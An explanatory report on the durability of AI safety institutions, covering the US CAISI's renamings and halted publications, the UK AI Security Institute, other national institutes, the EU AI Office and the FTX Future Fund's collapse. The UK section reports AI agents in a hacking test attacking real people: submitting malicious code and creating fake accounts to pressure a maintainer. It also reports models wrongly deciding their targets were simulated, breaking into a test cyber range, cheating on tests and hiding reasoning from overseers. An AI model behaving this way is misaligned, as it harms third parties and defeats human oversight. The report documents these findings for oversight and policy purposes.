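Being useful to the product seems to help a team survive. In September 2020, 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of language models. Two of the company's other responsible AI teams attended, but nobody had invited Gebru and Mitchell's team, which was more independent and less closely tied to the business. However, the people shipping the product decide what counts as useful. Microsoft's team tried to support product development and had a practical warning about Image Creator, but once its managers cared mainly about speed, they had little use for the team. Anthropic's old policy avoided this problem for a while by making safeguards a condition of launch, which made the people who built them indispensable.

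The beliefs of a company's leaders matter more when safety requires sacrifices. They are the most likely explanation for Anthropic's refusal to give way to the Pentagon, since no outside rule required it. But leaders who believe in safety don't always choose restraint. Anthropic's leaders gave up the promise to pause partly because they concluded that the world could become less safe if the company paused alone. A team that disagreed could not have overruled them. Leaders can also lose control of the company, as DeepMind's founders did when they sold it, or step back from running it, as Hassabis has now done.

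Formal rights have the worst record of the three, mainly because the companies that granted them could also take them back. Google kept its weapons pledge for less than seven years, and Anthropic kept its promise to pause for about two and a half. The Trust's right to approve reviewers may last longer, because the trustees don't report to Anthropic's managers. But that right dates only from April 2026, and it covers only who examines the company's risk reports. The company still decides whether to release a model.

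## The US AI Safety Institute after the 2025 change of administration

The US institute has had a difficult time under its government host, even though a government, unlike a company, has no product to ship or competitor to outrun. Donald Trump took office fourteen months after the institute opened. By November 2026, his administration had renamed it twice, parted with two of its directors, restricted what it published and drawn its staff closer to the White House. It had not closed the institute, whose testing of AI models seems to have continued throughout.

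### An institute with no law behind it

The Commerce Department created the institute in November 2023 at President Joe Biden's direction, as Mitchell (2026) notes in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Days earlier, Biden had signed an executive order on AI. An executive order instructs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, so a president can issue one quickly and the next president can revoke it just as quickly. Commerce put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which works on measurement and technical standards and mostly relies on companies to adopt them voluntarily.

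The institute's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News. The US institute's agreements with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are voluntary, so a company could stop sharing its models or a new administration could stop asking for them.

The institute's best protection may have been its usefulness to other agencies. In November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the election, it set up a taskforce to test whether AI models could help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons or with cyberattacks. Closing the institute would have meant finding someone else to run the taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members, which included the Defense Department, Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories.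 By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

### From safety to standards

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. This removed the instructions behind much of the institute's work but did not abolish the institute, because Commerce had set it up and could keep it. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in early February. Later that month, the press reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss hundreds of employees still on probation. Probation covers the first year or two of a federal job, when the government can dismiss people with little process. Such a cut would have hit the institute harder than NIST's older offices, because it was fifteen months old and must have hired many of its people recently. It is unclear how many people the institute lost, but it kept enough to carry on.

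In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". He said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's standards were voluntary. In the same statement he promised that the centre would keep AI systems secure. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, the institute's main role stayed more or less the same. It would still evaluate models, help industry write voluntary standards and coordinate testing with other agencies.

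Some advocates of more AI oversight welcomed the announcement. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He thought the challenge now was for lawmakers to give the centre enough resources and authority.

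For most of the next year, events bore Carson out. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the centre the extra task of studying whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points and, "as appropriate", publishing the results. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, quotes the instruction in a letter to Lutnick. In May 2026 the centre signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change from the administration's earlier preference for innovation without guardrails. By then, however, the centre had lost a director.

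### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the centre. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that Burns started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. The Post's anonymous sources said that officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration over military use of its models. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, adds, also citing the Post, that the White House acted after realising where he had worked.

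The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, published a milder version the same Thursday. Mitchell reported there that Commerce had picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve, which implied that he had not yet begun. The site later corrected its article, which had first said Burns would leave the centre.

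The two versions conflict less than they seem to, since anyone in the first week of a federal job is still being onboarded, but they differ on who made the decision and why. Commerce said only that it wanted to go in a different direction. The Post's account is more convincing, despite its anonymous sources, because it explains the timing. A department that had simply found a stronger candidate would usually have done so before the first one started work.

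If the Post is right, the centre also has a recruitment problem. Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of them learned at the companies that build those models. Mitchell notes a report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was using Anthropic's Mythos model that same month, so the administration was not avoiding the company altogether.

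Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, resigned on 20 July after three months. A Commerce official then told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment "was always intended to be temporary". Commerce had not said so in April, when it called Fall "the next Director" and praised him for bringing the scientific leadership needed for America to lead the world in evaluating AI models.

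The official also said that Arvind Raman, the new director of NIST, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Raman had taken office on 30 June, so he must have begun almost at once. That timing would fit equally well with a planned succession or with Fall having already said he was leaving. In his letter to Lutnick, Khanna cited press reports that the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns. *SCOOP* (Axios and Mitchell, 2026) reported only a resignation, and Fall's reasons are not public.

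Raman became acting director while also running NIST. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by November.

### The halt in publication

In June 2026 the White House also restricted what the centre could publish. On 2 June Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order on testing advanced models that gave much of the work to other agencies. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency would develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and would decide which models were powerful enough for the order to cover. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

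A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story and names one of those officials as Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director. The Journal's sources expected the centre to keep testing models in private. Some officials thought the order had assigned a new group to do what the centre already did.

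The government had a reasonable case for some secrecy but did not apply it consistently. Officials feared that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and attackers might learn from a detailed public report which model to use and for what. But NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, so the centre must have finished the assessment after the pause began. In July NIST published a joint assessment with the British institute of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. The two institutes found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so publishing that finding carried much the same risk as a report on an American model would have.

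ABC News therefore slightly overstates the change when it reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research. Both known exceptions concern Chinese models, which suggests that the administration was more willing to publicise faults in foreign products than in American ones. But Khanna complained that the centre had also stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the Action Plan had specifically asked for. A wish to embarrass China would not explain that. The restriction may have resulted from separate decisions by different officials rather than from a single policy.

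In May, Commerce also removed without explanation the part of its website that described the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer is an AI news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

Members of both parties objected. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the administration to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help outside researchers, and praised the centre's earlier work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Budd evidently thought that the decision lay with the White House. He addressed his letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and sent only a copy to Lutnick, whose department houses the centre.

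In a letter on 13 August, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify by 1 September the removal of the two directors, the missing web page and the blocked reports. In November the White House still did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

### "Super intelligence" and the White House

The centre's third and present name, abbreviated to CAISSI, had little to do with its own work. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* says the new term better captures the technology's promise and rapid progress. Lutnick had chosen the 2025 name deliberately, whereas the 2026 change came from a rule that applied to every department.

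NIST now tells the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. This seems to leave less room for the risk of people losing control of an AI system, which is hard to demonstrate before it happens. But the centre's research blog covers AI agents that cheat on tests, which is part of that problem. NIST also expects the centre, which looks for faults in American models, to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

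Meanwhile, control of the centre was moving to the White House. The plan to transfer three of its senior officials there became public in October. According to Reuters, a senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around April, the month Burns was removed. If so, Cairncross was already helping to manage the centre when he told it to stop publishing in June, and Budd had written to the officials responsible for it.

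The informal reporting line that former officials described to the Associated Press is hard to challenge, because Congress has no document to examine and it isn't clear who is responsible for a decision. Other bodies also gained influence over AI that autumn. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported. He also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responsible for coordinating AI policy that month.

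### Five separate powers

It helps to separate the administration's powers over the centre, because it used some of them heavily and one hardly at all.

| Power | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Lutnick dropped "safety" in 2025; Trump's order removed "AI" in 2026 | The same office inside NIST |
| Mission | More attention to foreign models, American competitiveness and risks that testers can demonstrate | Voluntary agreements, testing before release and work on standards |
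| Appointments | Two directors left within three months of each other; an acting director took over | Much of the technical staff, at least until July 2026 |
| Budget | A loan added about $5 million a year | Congress's $10 million a year |
| Publication | White House officials paused public reports in June 2026 | Private testing, and at least two published assessments of Chinese models |

The budget, which Congress controls, is the only one of the five areas in which the centre's position did not worsen. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The executive branch could change the other four areas without asking Congress, and it changed all of them. This pattern is the best evidence that the way Biden's administration created the institute left it vulnerable. It is only one case, though,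 and the budget may have held steady because nobody thought $10 million was worth cutting.

The appointments and the pause in publication damaged the centre more than its two changes of name. In July 2026 it still employed Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety, although its own name no longer included the word "safety". But it had no permanent director, and so no senior official whose only job was to argue for it. Without public reports, outsiders could not tell whether its tests were good or whether anyone in government acted on them.

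### Whether closeness to the president helps

Optimists say that the centre never stopped testing, and that being closer to the White House could bring it more prominence and money. The first claim is largely true. Two sources told Transformer in July that the centre was testing advanced models as it always had. The taskforce from 2024 had grown, and OpenAI had publicly asked for the centre to be strengthened.

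It is less clear that the tests affected anything. In mid-2026 the government restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that the centre was only peripherally involved in these decisions. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company took it offline, and Fall held technical meetings with the company afterwards. But the outcome depended mostly on a struggle for influence among the treasury secretary, the president's chief of staff, a former White House AI adviser and several business leaders. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published about these models list several weaknesses that the British institute found but none that the centre found, though the centre may have reported some privately.

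This episode partly supports the case for moving the centre closer to the White House. If a few people around the president make the decisions, testers at Commerce will hear about them late. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with Commerce prompted the planned move. But if Kratsios and Cairncross had been helping to run the centre since April, it had some access to the White House throughout these disputes and gained little from it. It also had not received a larger budget by November. Supporters of the move could answer that two sets of managers are worse than one, and that the centre will gain influence only when the transfer is complete, which is possible but untested.

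Whether the move is worth its risks depends on whom the centre is for. If its main job is to advise the president, it makes sense for the centre to answer to the president's staff, and secrecy does fairly little harm. But if the public, other governments and rival companies are also meant to trust its results, people whose job is to promote American AI should not manage it. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts. Nobody has reported the White House changing one of the centre's findings, but there are so few public reports that a change would be hard to notice.

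### What a statute could change

Congress has twice begun to give the institute a legal basis. In 2024 the House science committee approved a bill to establish a centre on AI (Tech Policy Press, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*), but the bill did not become law. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) with support from both parties, and the committee approved it by 29 votes to 0. The official descriptions of the two bills are nearly identical, except that the 2024 centre would have evaluated the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems and the 2026 version omits those words.

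Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would rename the body again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress would have to vote separately to provide the money. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. According to Transformer, a House rule prevented the committee from going above $20 million.

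The bill seems to have gone no further, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. Until it passes, the centre's only legal backing is the money Congress provides each year.

A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, and might make it easier to recruit people who want a job that will outlast an election. It would not necessarily have prevented what happened in 2026, since NIST has had a statute since 1901 and that did not protect the unit inside it. A law that merely established the centre would still let the White House choose its director and withhold its reports. To prevent this, Congress would have to give the director a fixed term, or require the centre to publish its results unless it could show a specific security reason not to.

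The bill also would not require companies to submit their models or act on the centre's findings. A broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have moved the centre out of NIST and had it license private auditors for the leading AI companies. That draft stalled because it would also have overridden many state AI laws. Commerce exists to promote economic growth and may not welcome warnings about a profitable industry, so some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, State or Defense, all of which also answer to the president.

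## The UK AI Security Institute and other state bodies

Britain and the United States opened their AI testing bodies in the same month, gave them similar jobs and passed no laws to protect them. Britain's, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has since worked under three prime ministers from two parties. In July 2026 the government broke up the department that housed it, but AISI continued elsewhere and soon received more money. It is the best evidence so far that a safety institution can last inside a government, though no government has yet wanted to stop it.

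### From a Conservative taskforce to a Labour institute

AISI grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in April 2023 to study the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. That November Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) calls it the world's first government-backed AI safety body. IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* quotes its stated mission, which was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI".

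Sunak lost the general election eight months later. Keir Starmer's Labour government planned an AI bill that would have turned the institute into an "arm's length government body", according to eWeek. Ministers fund such bodies but do not manage them day to day, so the change would have given AISI some independence. The bill never became law, and AISI stayed a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

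Labour changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, the technology secretary (Kyle, 2025) said that the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and closer ties to the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

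Kyle presented all this as a better description of what the institute had always done, but critics saw a change of direction. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to the turn towards defence and warned that advanced models could themselves endanger national security because they are easy to attack. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* linked the new name to Britain's refusal that week to sign an international declaration on ethical AI in Paris, and suggested that the government was following the United States away from regulation.

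The critics' concern about bias was reasonable. Kyle said other parts of the department were addressing it through a competition for technical solutions and work on AI assurance. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, called the law in this area "patchy and confused" and noted that no single body co-ordinates the regulation of AI. AISI could not have filled that gap because it is not a regulator, but its researchers might have produced evidence for those that are.

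The renaming was at most a mild case of repurposing. The institute has not abandoned the more speculative dangers, despite fears that it would. Kyle's statement allowed for risks that come "from the models themselves" and not from people misusing them, and AISI was still studying such risks in 2026. It has also published work on how AI models persuade people, which is not a narrow security topic.

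### Money, staff and a new address

The 2025 spending review gave AISI £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reports that the £2 billion covers the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. If AISI's share covers the same period, it is £60 million a year, or roughly $80 million. That fits the Associated Press's estimate, carried by ABC News, that the US institute has about one-eighth of AISI's budget. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced a further £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say how many years the money covers.

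The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. It describes its structure as unique within the government and designed to let it "operate like a startup". The Future of Humanity Institute was also part of a large bureaucracy, but it struggled to fit new staff into Oxford's pay scales, whereas the government was willing to make exceptions for AISI.

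AISI's place in government changed abruptly when Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, divided the science department's work among other departments. The science department had existed for just over three years, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, while a separate UK government announcement placed it in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which takes in the core of the Cabinet Office. At the end of November, AISI's website still described it as part of the old department.

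AISI looks for faults in AI, but it shares a host with the prime minister's new AI Taskforce, which directs the government's AI strategy and promotes the use of AI for economic growth and public services. The US institute has the same problem at the Commerce Department. Burnham also brought AISI closer to the head of government a few months before the White House's plan to do the same with the US institute became public. AISI has continued to publish, so being close to the head of government does not seem to silence an institute unless the people at the centre want it silenced.

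AISI still has no statutory basis. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give it legal powers. Answering for the government, Clark (2025) said in *AI Security Institute* that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use by existing regulators. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee AISI access to new models before release. It also warned that such cooperation does not oblige a company to disclose an incident, or to act when AISI's assessment of a model is worse than the company's own. The committee listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

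Ministers have moved some way towards legislation. In September 2026 the government declined to support a bill to ban superintelligent AI but was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). A month later the AI minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Neither statement committed the government to giving AISI its own powers.

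### Unwelcome findings

In 2026 AISI reported a security incident in its own testing. It tests AI models' hacking ability under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters off and access to the open internet. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, says that staff had run one hacking challenge 122 times and that in 10 of those runs an AI agent had acted against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and that nobody was harmed.

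The disclosure came 13 days after the announcement that AISI was moving to the centre of government. A new prime minister would have had good reason not to want his testing body to draw attention to an attack on the public, even a failed one, but AISI published promptly and in detail. It is not known whether anyone discussed keeping the attack quiet, and the people the agents had targeted might have made it public anyway.

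In October it published a second investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the challenge in simulation and studied the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers advised testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model seems to think it is in a simulation, which companies could otherwise use as an excuse.

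These findings could not have pleased Anthropic, which can withdraw AISI's access to its models. But the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) notes that Anthropic had done its own analysis, so the company was not trying to suppress the subject.

Two more reports followed in December. One described how two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) in every completed run, though AISI admitted that a setup error had given them extra access. The other, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, concluded that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without showing the reasoning that overseers rely on.

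AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), gave the institute's bluntest warning at the end of November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

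Burnham had asked AISI to publish the letter, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He quoted it to a parliamentary committee the same day to support his call for an AI agreement among the G20 countries, whose meetings Britain will chair in 2027. The letter was unwelcome news, but it was useful to the government, so it is weak evidence that AISI could publish something a prime minister wanted to suppress. AISI's August report on its own accident is better evidence, because nobody in government gained anything from it.

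### Why it has lasted

Both main parties have a stake in AISI, which the Conservatives founded and Labour expanded. Burnham told MPs that he gave "credit to Rishi Sunak" for establishing what he called a global asset (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's two directors under Labour, had been Sunak's adviser on AI. The Commons committee that praised AISI's "invaluable work" includes Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members.

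But the US institute also had defenders in both parties, and they could only write letters and draft bills while the White House made the decisions. Cross-party support seems to help mainly when it includes the people who run the host. A British prime minister usually controls both the departments and a majority in the Commons, so the politicians who support AISI have largely been the same ones who oversee it.

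AISI's size is a weaker explanation. A large budget lets it hire people and buy computing power, but the Future of Humanity Institute closed with millions unspent, and Burnham broke up a department whose budget was far larger than AISI's. AISI's funding seems to be more a result of the government's support than a cause of it.

The staff are probably harder to replace than the money. OpenAI and Anthropic have published lists of weaknesses that AISI found in their models, so its testers can tell the companies things they did not already know. A minister told MPs in May 2026 that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies, according to Westminster Brief. A government that closed AISI would lose its testers' knowledge and might need years to rebuild it. The government could also lose that knowledge if the companies hired AISI's staff, and the Commons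 committee wanted it to protect its access to talent.

AISI has at least survived changes at the top. The online encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute* lists Adam Beaumont as interim director in early 2026, so the present directors are recent. In September Jade Leung, who had played a leading role in setting up AISI, gave up her full-time posts as its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she did so because of personal circumstances and will continue to give strategic advice as AISI's vice-chair. Three months is too short to judge the effect, but AISI's publications have not slowed. Founder dependence looks much weaker at AISI than at Oxford.

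Beaumont had previously been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and his appointment shows how close AISI is to the security services. That closeness makes AISI useful to officials whom few prime ministers want to antagonise. Similar ties may have protected the US institute, whose taskforce with defence and intelligence agencies grew while the White House was restricting the institute's reports. Usefulness to security agencies may explain why both governments kept testing models, but it can't explain why only the UK kept publishing freely. Agencies that work in secret might even prefer AISI to publish less.

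The simplest explanation for AISI's survival is that each new government wanted it. Starmer's ministers planned to strengthen it and then gave it money. Burnham wanted Britain to lead international talks on AI, and AISI gave him experts to offer other countries. The US institute, by contrast, passed to a president who had campaigned against the executive order behind much of its work. This explanation fits the facts better than the others, but it is close to saying that AISI survived because nobody tried to close it.

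AISI's lack of power may also have helped it survive. It can embarrass a company but cannot delay a product, so companies have little reason to lobby against it and some reason to welcome free expert testing. The Commons committee's list implies that someone should have the power to halt a release. If Parliament gave AISI that power, AISI would be more useful, but companies would have more reason to oppose it.

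### What Britain has not tested

No prime minister has yet been hostile to AISI's purpose, but one who was could move, rename or shrink it by announcement. Burnham moved it that way in July 2026. The spending plans appear to run to March 2030, past the next general election, which must take place by August 2029, but a new government can rewrite them. Support from Labour and the Conservatives would matter less if another party won.

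AISI has not publicly contradicted ministers on something that mattered to them. If it concluded that a model was unsafe while the government was negotiating a large investment from its developer, the minister would have a reason to ask for a delay or softer wording, and AISI's directors are civil servants with no legal duty to publish. A company could also refuse to hand over a model, and AISI could not compel it to. Outsiders can say only that neither event has become public.

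### Canada, South Korea and Japan

The national institutes in Japan and Canada have also outlasted the leaders who founded them. Japan opened its institute in February 2024 under Fumio Kishida and kept it under Shigeru Ishiba and then Sanae Takaichi. Canada opened one under Justin Trudeau in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years, and kept it after Mark Carney replaced him four months later. But the same party stayed in power in both countries, so the new prime ministers had little reason to undo their predecessors' work.

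South Korea's AI safety institute survived a change of government within its first year. It opened in late November 2024, a week before President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Parliament impeached Yoon, the constitutional court removed him, and Lee Jae-myung of the rival Democratic Party won the election in June 2025. Lee wanted to make the country a leading AI power, and the institute's host, an established government research centre for electronics, did not change with the president. A law that took effect in January 2026 also gives the science minister a legal basis for running a safety institute.

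Safety institutes have passed smoothly from one party to its rival in two countries, including Britain, but not in a third. In both smooth transitions, the incoming leader favoured AI research and had not campaigned against the institute. Three cases are too few to show how often a change of party endangers an institute, but they suggest that the incoming leader's attitude matters more than the change itself.

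### The EU AI Office and the protection of law

The European Union has gone furthest in writing a safety body's tasks into law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened its AI Office in 2024. The AI Act, passed the same year, gives the Commission powers that AISI lacks, and the Commission exercises them through the Office. It can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models, order a company to reduce a serious risk and, as a last resort, restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

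In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act before much of it had taken effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review, reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Many of those duties had been due to start less than a week after the amendment took effect.

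The law protected the Office itself fairly well. National authorities enforce most of the high-risk rules, so the delay mainly affected their work, not the Office's supervision of general-purpose models. The Commission had originally proposed that the Office supervise more systems. It also had to publish that proposal and win the agreement of the European Parliament and the member governments, which took about eight months. Opponents could read the text and argue about it, while those who objected when the White House paused the US institute's reports had no comparable document.

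But the law did not protect the timetable. The Commission, which houses the Office, proposed the delay itself. A host has to act slowly and in public to change a statute, but it can still do so if it has enough votes.

The AI Act also leaves the Commission with many of a host's ordinary powers. The Commission appoints the AI Office's head, decides how many people work there and can choose not to pursue a case. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date when the Office's powers over general-purpose models would become enforceable, so the Office has had only four months to use them. The US government objects to foreign regulation of its technology, so a large fine against an American company would test the Commission's willingness to support the Office far more severely than the amendment did.

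## Dependence on a single funder: FTX, Good Ventures and the Long-Term Future Fund

A charity with its own board, staff and bank account can still depend on one outsider for most of its budget. In AI safety, that outsider has usually been a very rich donor. OpenAI could turn to investors after Musk left, but most safety charities have nothing an investor would want to buy.

Between 2022 and 2026, three funders stopped some or all of their giving, each for a different reason. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt within nine months of launching a large charitable fund. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, chose to stop funding some kinds of work. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which gave away other people's donations, decided they had better uses for their time. All three had close ties to effective altruism,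 a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Some organisations relied on more than one of these funders.

### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Foundation launched its Future Fund in February 2022 to pay for work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) said the fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and could in principle give away $1 billion. Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder. Three of his colleagues also made large contributions, but their fortunes came from the same business, so the fund effectively had one source of money.

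The fund wanted to give quickly. It gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to spend on projects they knew about, and it typically approved or rejected their choices within 72 hours. Its open call drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks. By mid-June 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments.

| How the fund found the project | AI grants | Money for AI | All grants | All money |
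|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 60 | $11m | 168 | $31m |
| Open call | 15 | $5m | 69 | $27m |
| The fund's own staff | 1 | $5m | 25 | $73m |
| Total (rounded) | 76 | $20m | 262 | $132m |

AI received about 15 per cent of the money but 29 per cent of the grants. The $20 million figure is a rough guide to what the fund gave to AI safety, because some of the money listed under effective altruism probably helped the same people and the fund kept giving after June. It was still a lot for a field that McAleese put at about 400 people in 2022. Assuming a researcher costs $200,000 a year, $20 million would employ 100 people for a year. Most of the AI grants came through regrantors and averaged about $180,000, so many of the recipients were presumably individuals and new groups with no reserves.

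The FTX Future Fund's five staff resigned on 10 November 2022. In their letter, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions" about the legitimacy of the business that financed the fund. They expected the fund to break many of its promises to grantees. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported the letter the next day, as FTX filed for bankruptcy. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

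It is unclear how much the fund left unpaid. A grantee with a signed agreement might have been able to claim against the bankrupt company, but would have had to wait alongside customers who had lost their savings. Someone who had left a job to take a two-year grant needed the next payment within weeks. The letter's signatories offered to answer grantees' questions in a personal capacity, but could do little else because they no longer had access to any money.

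### How a clawback works

Grantees who had already received their money could still lose it. When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, the people who manage what is left of it, known as the estate, have to recover as much as they can for its creditors. They can ask a court to reverse payments the company made in the two years before it failed, and sometimes earlier, which is called a clawback. The estate can win if the company made the payment to cheat its creditors, or if it was already insolvent and got too little in return. A supplier who honestly sold FTX computers at a fair price could keep the money, but a charity had given FTX nothing of similar value, so it could have to return a grant even if it had acted in good faith.

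Effective Ventures, which housed many of the movement's organisations, consisted of two charities, one British and one American. Its *EV updates* (December 2023) announced that the two had paid FTX's estate $26,786,503, which was everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity's share was $4,246,503, according to *Charity Inquiry* (2024), a report by the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, which leaves $22,540,000 for the American charity.

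The British charity could pay this fairly easily because it still held £3.3 million and $300,000 of the money when FTX collapsed. At that month's exchange rate, this was close to the sum it eventually returned. Its trustees set the money aside and asked the National Crime Agency for permission to handle funds that might be the proceeds of crime. They could then wait for the lawyers to settle the matter. A charity that had spent the money on salaries would have had to find the same sum elsewhere.

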